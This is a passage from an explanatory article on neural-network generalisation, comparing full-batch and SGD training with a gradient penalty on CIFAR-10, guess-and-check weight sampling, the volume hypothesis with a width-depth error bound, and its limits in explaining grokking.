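| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as long, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on gradient size added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and higher learning rate added | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

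The 20-point gap at the start arose mostly because the comparison used equal numbers of epochs, which gave the full-batch network only 300 updates. This also left weight decay little time to act. Even with momentum and no opposing gradient, weight decay at these settings would have shrunk a weight by only about 7 per cent over the whole run. Training for longer and limiting the gradient size closed about nine-tenths of the gap.

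The gradient penalty closed most of the rest. It is based on theoretical work showing that SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L_b(θ)‖²,

where L_b is the loss on batch b. The second term favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient, not just the training set as a whole. Geiping and colleagues added this term to the loss explicitly, using fixed blocks of images in place of random batches. Adding it to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has the same effect.

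Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient didn't work. One kind lowered accuracy to 61 per cent and another raised it only to 79 per cent. The training procedure still randomly flipped and cropped the images during these runs, but removing this randomness made little difference. With ten fixed variants of every image, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy and SGD reached 95.20 per cent.

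This shows that good generalisation on CIFAR-10 doesn't require random batches. But the penalty uses the gradients of small blocks of images, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can do equally well using only the gradient of the whole training set. Full-batch training also took ten times as many passes through the data.

### Networks found without gradients

Networks may be able to generalise without random batches or even gradients. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called guess and check, which draws every weight at random and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The method doesn't favour any of the networks that fit the training data over the others, yet those it found generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

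They conclude that the optimiser's implicit bias isn't needed to explain generalisation. They explain it instead by the volume hypothesis, under which weights that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights than weights that merely fit the training set. Their network, with more than 10,000 parameters, could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but random guessing tended not to find such solutions.

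*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 13 optimisers on one image network. With all 13, the network generalised far better than a linear model, which also suggests that much of its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of optimiser.

Guess and check works only for very small training sets. A classifier that guessed at random between two classes would fit 16 examples about once in 65,536 tries, and each additional example would double the number of tries needed. Chiang and colleagues therefore used two classes and between 2 and 32 training images. They also compared only networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In a talk on the work, they noted that SGD would do much better without this restriction.

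*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. The original experiments used starting weights between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range for this network. By the time such a network classifies the training images correctly, its logits are large and its gradients tiny, so SGD almost stops changing the weights.

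The table gives average test accuracy for 2,000 networks per method, trained to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 images.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so most of the improvement over chance in this example comes without an optimiser, and SGD adds another 13 points. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, accuracy improved in almost every case, even though those networks already fitted the training images.

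They also varied the network's size. Making it wider improved the results of SGD but not those of guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making it deeper worsened the results of guess and check and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These results come from training sets of at most 32 images, and depth may well help with more data.

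Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the volume hypothesis a firmer theoretical basis. They consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are a random choice among all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then the large network's error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD/n,

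leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in a vast number of ways, so weights that implement a simple rule take up a lot of space.

For example, if a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, a network of width 100 and depth 5 needs many more than 15,000 examples before the bound becomes useful. Doubling the large network's width doubles that figure, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The theory also covers wrong labels, but the error bound is then roughly the large network's width times the fraction of labels that are wrong, so at width 100 it gives no guarantee once 1 per cent are wrong.

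The volume hypothesis can't fully explain grokking, in which a network reaches a memorising solution first and generalises later. Volume alone doesn't explain why the network leaves memorising solutions if they are common, and if they are rare, the optimiser must favour them early in training. Whether they are rare may depend on the size of the weights, because Liu and colleagues found that networks held at a smaller weight norm generalised almost without delay. Guess and check, which samples random weights until they fit the training data, can't show how rare they are for modular addition, since fitting just ten pairs modulo 97 by chance would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ tries.
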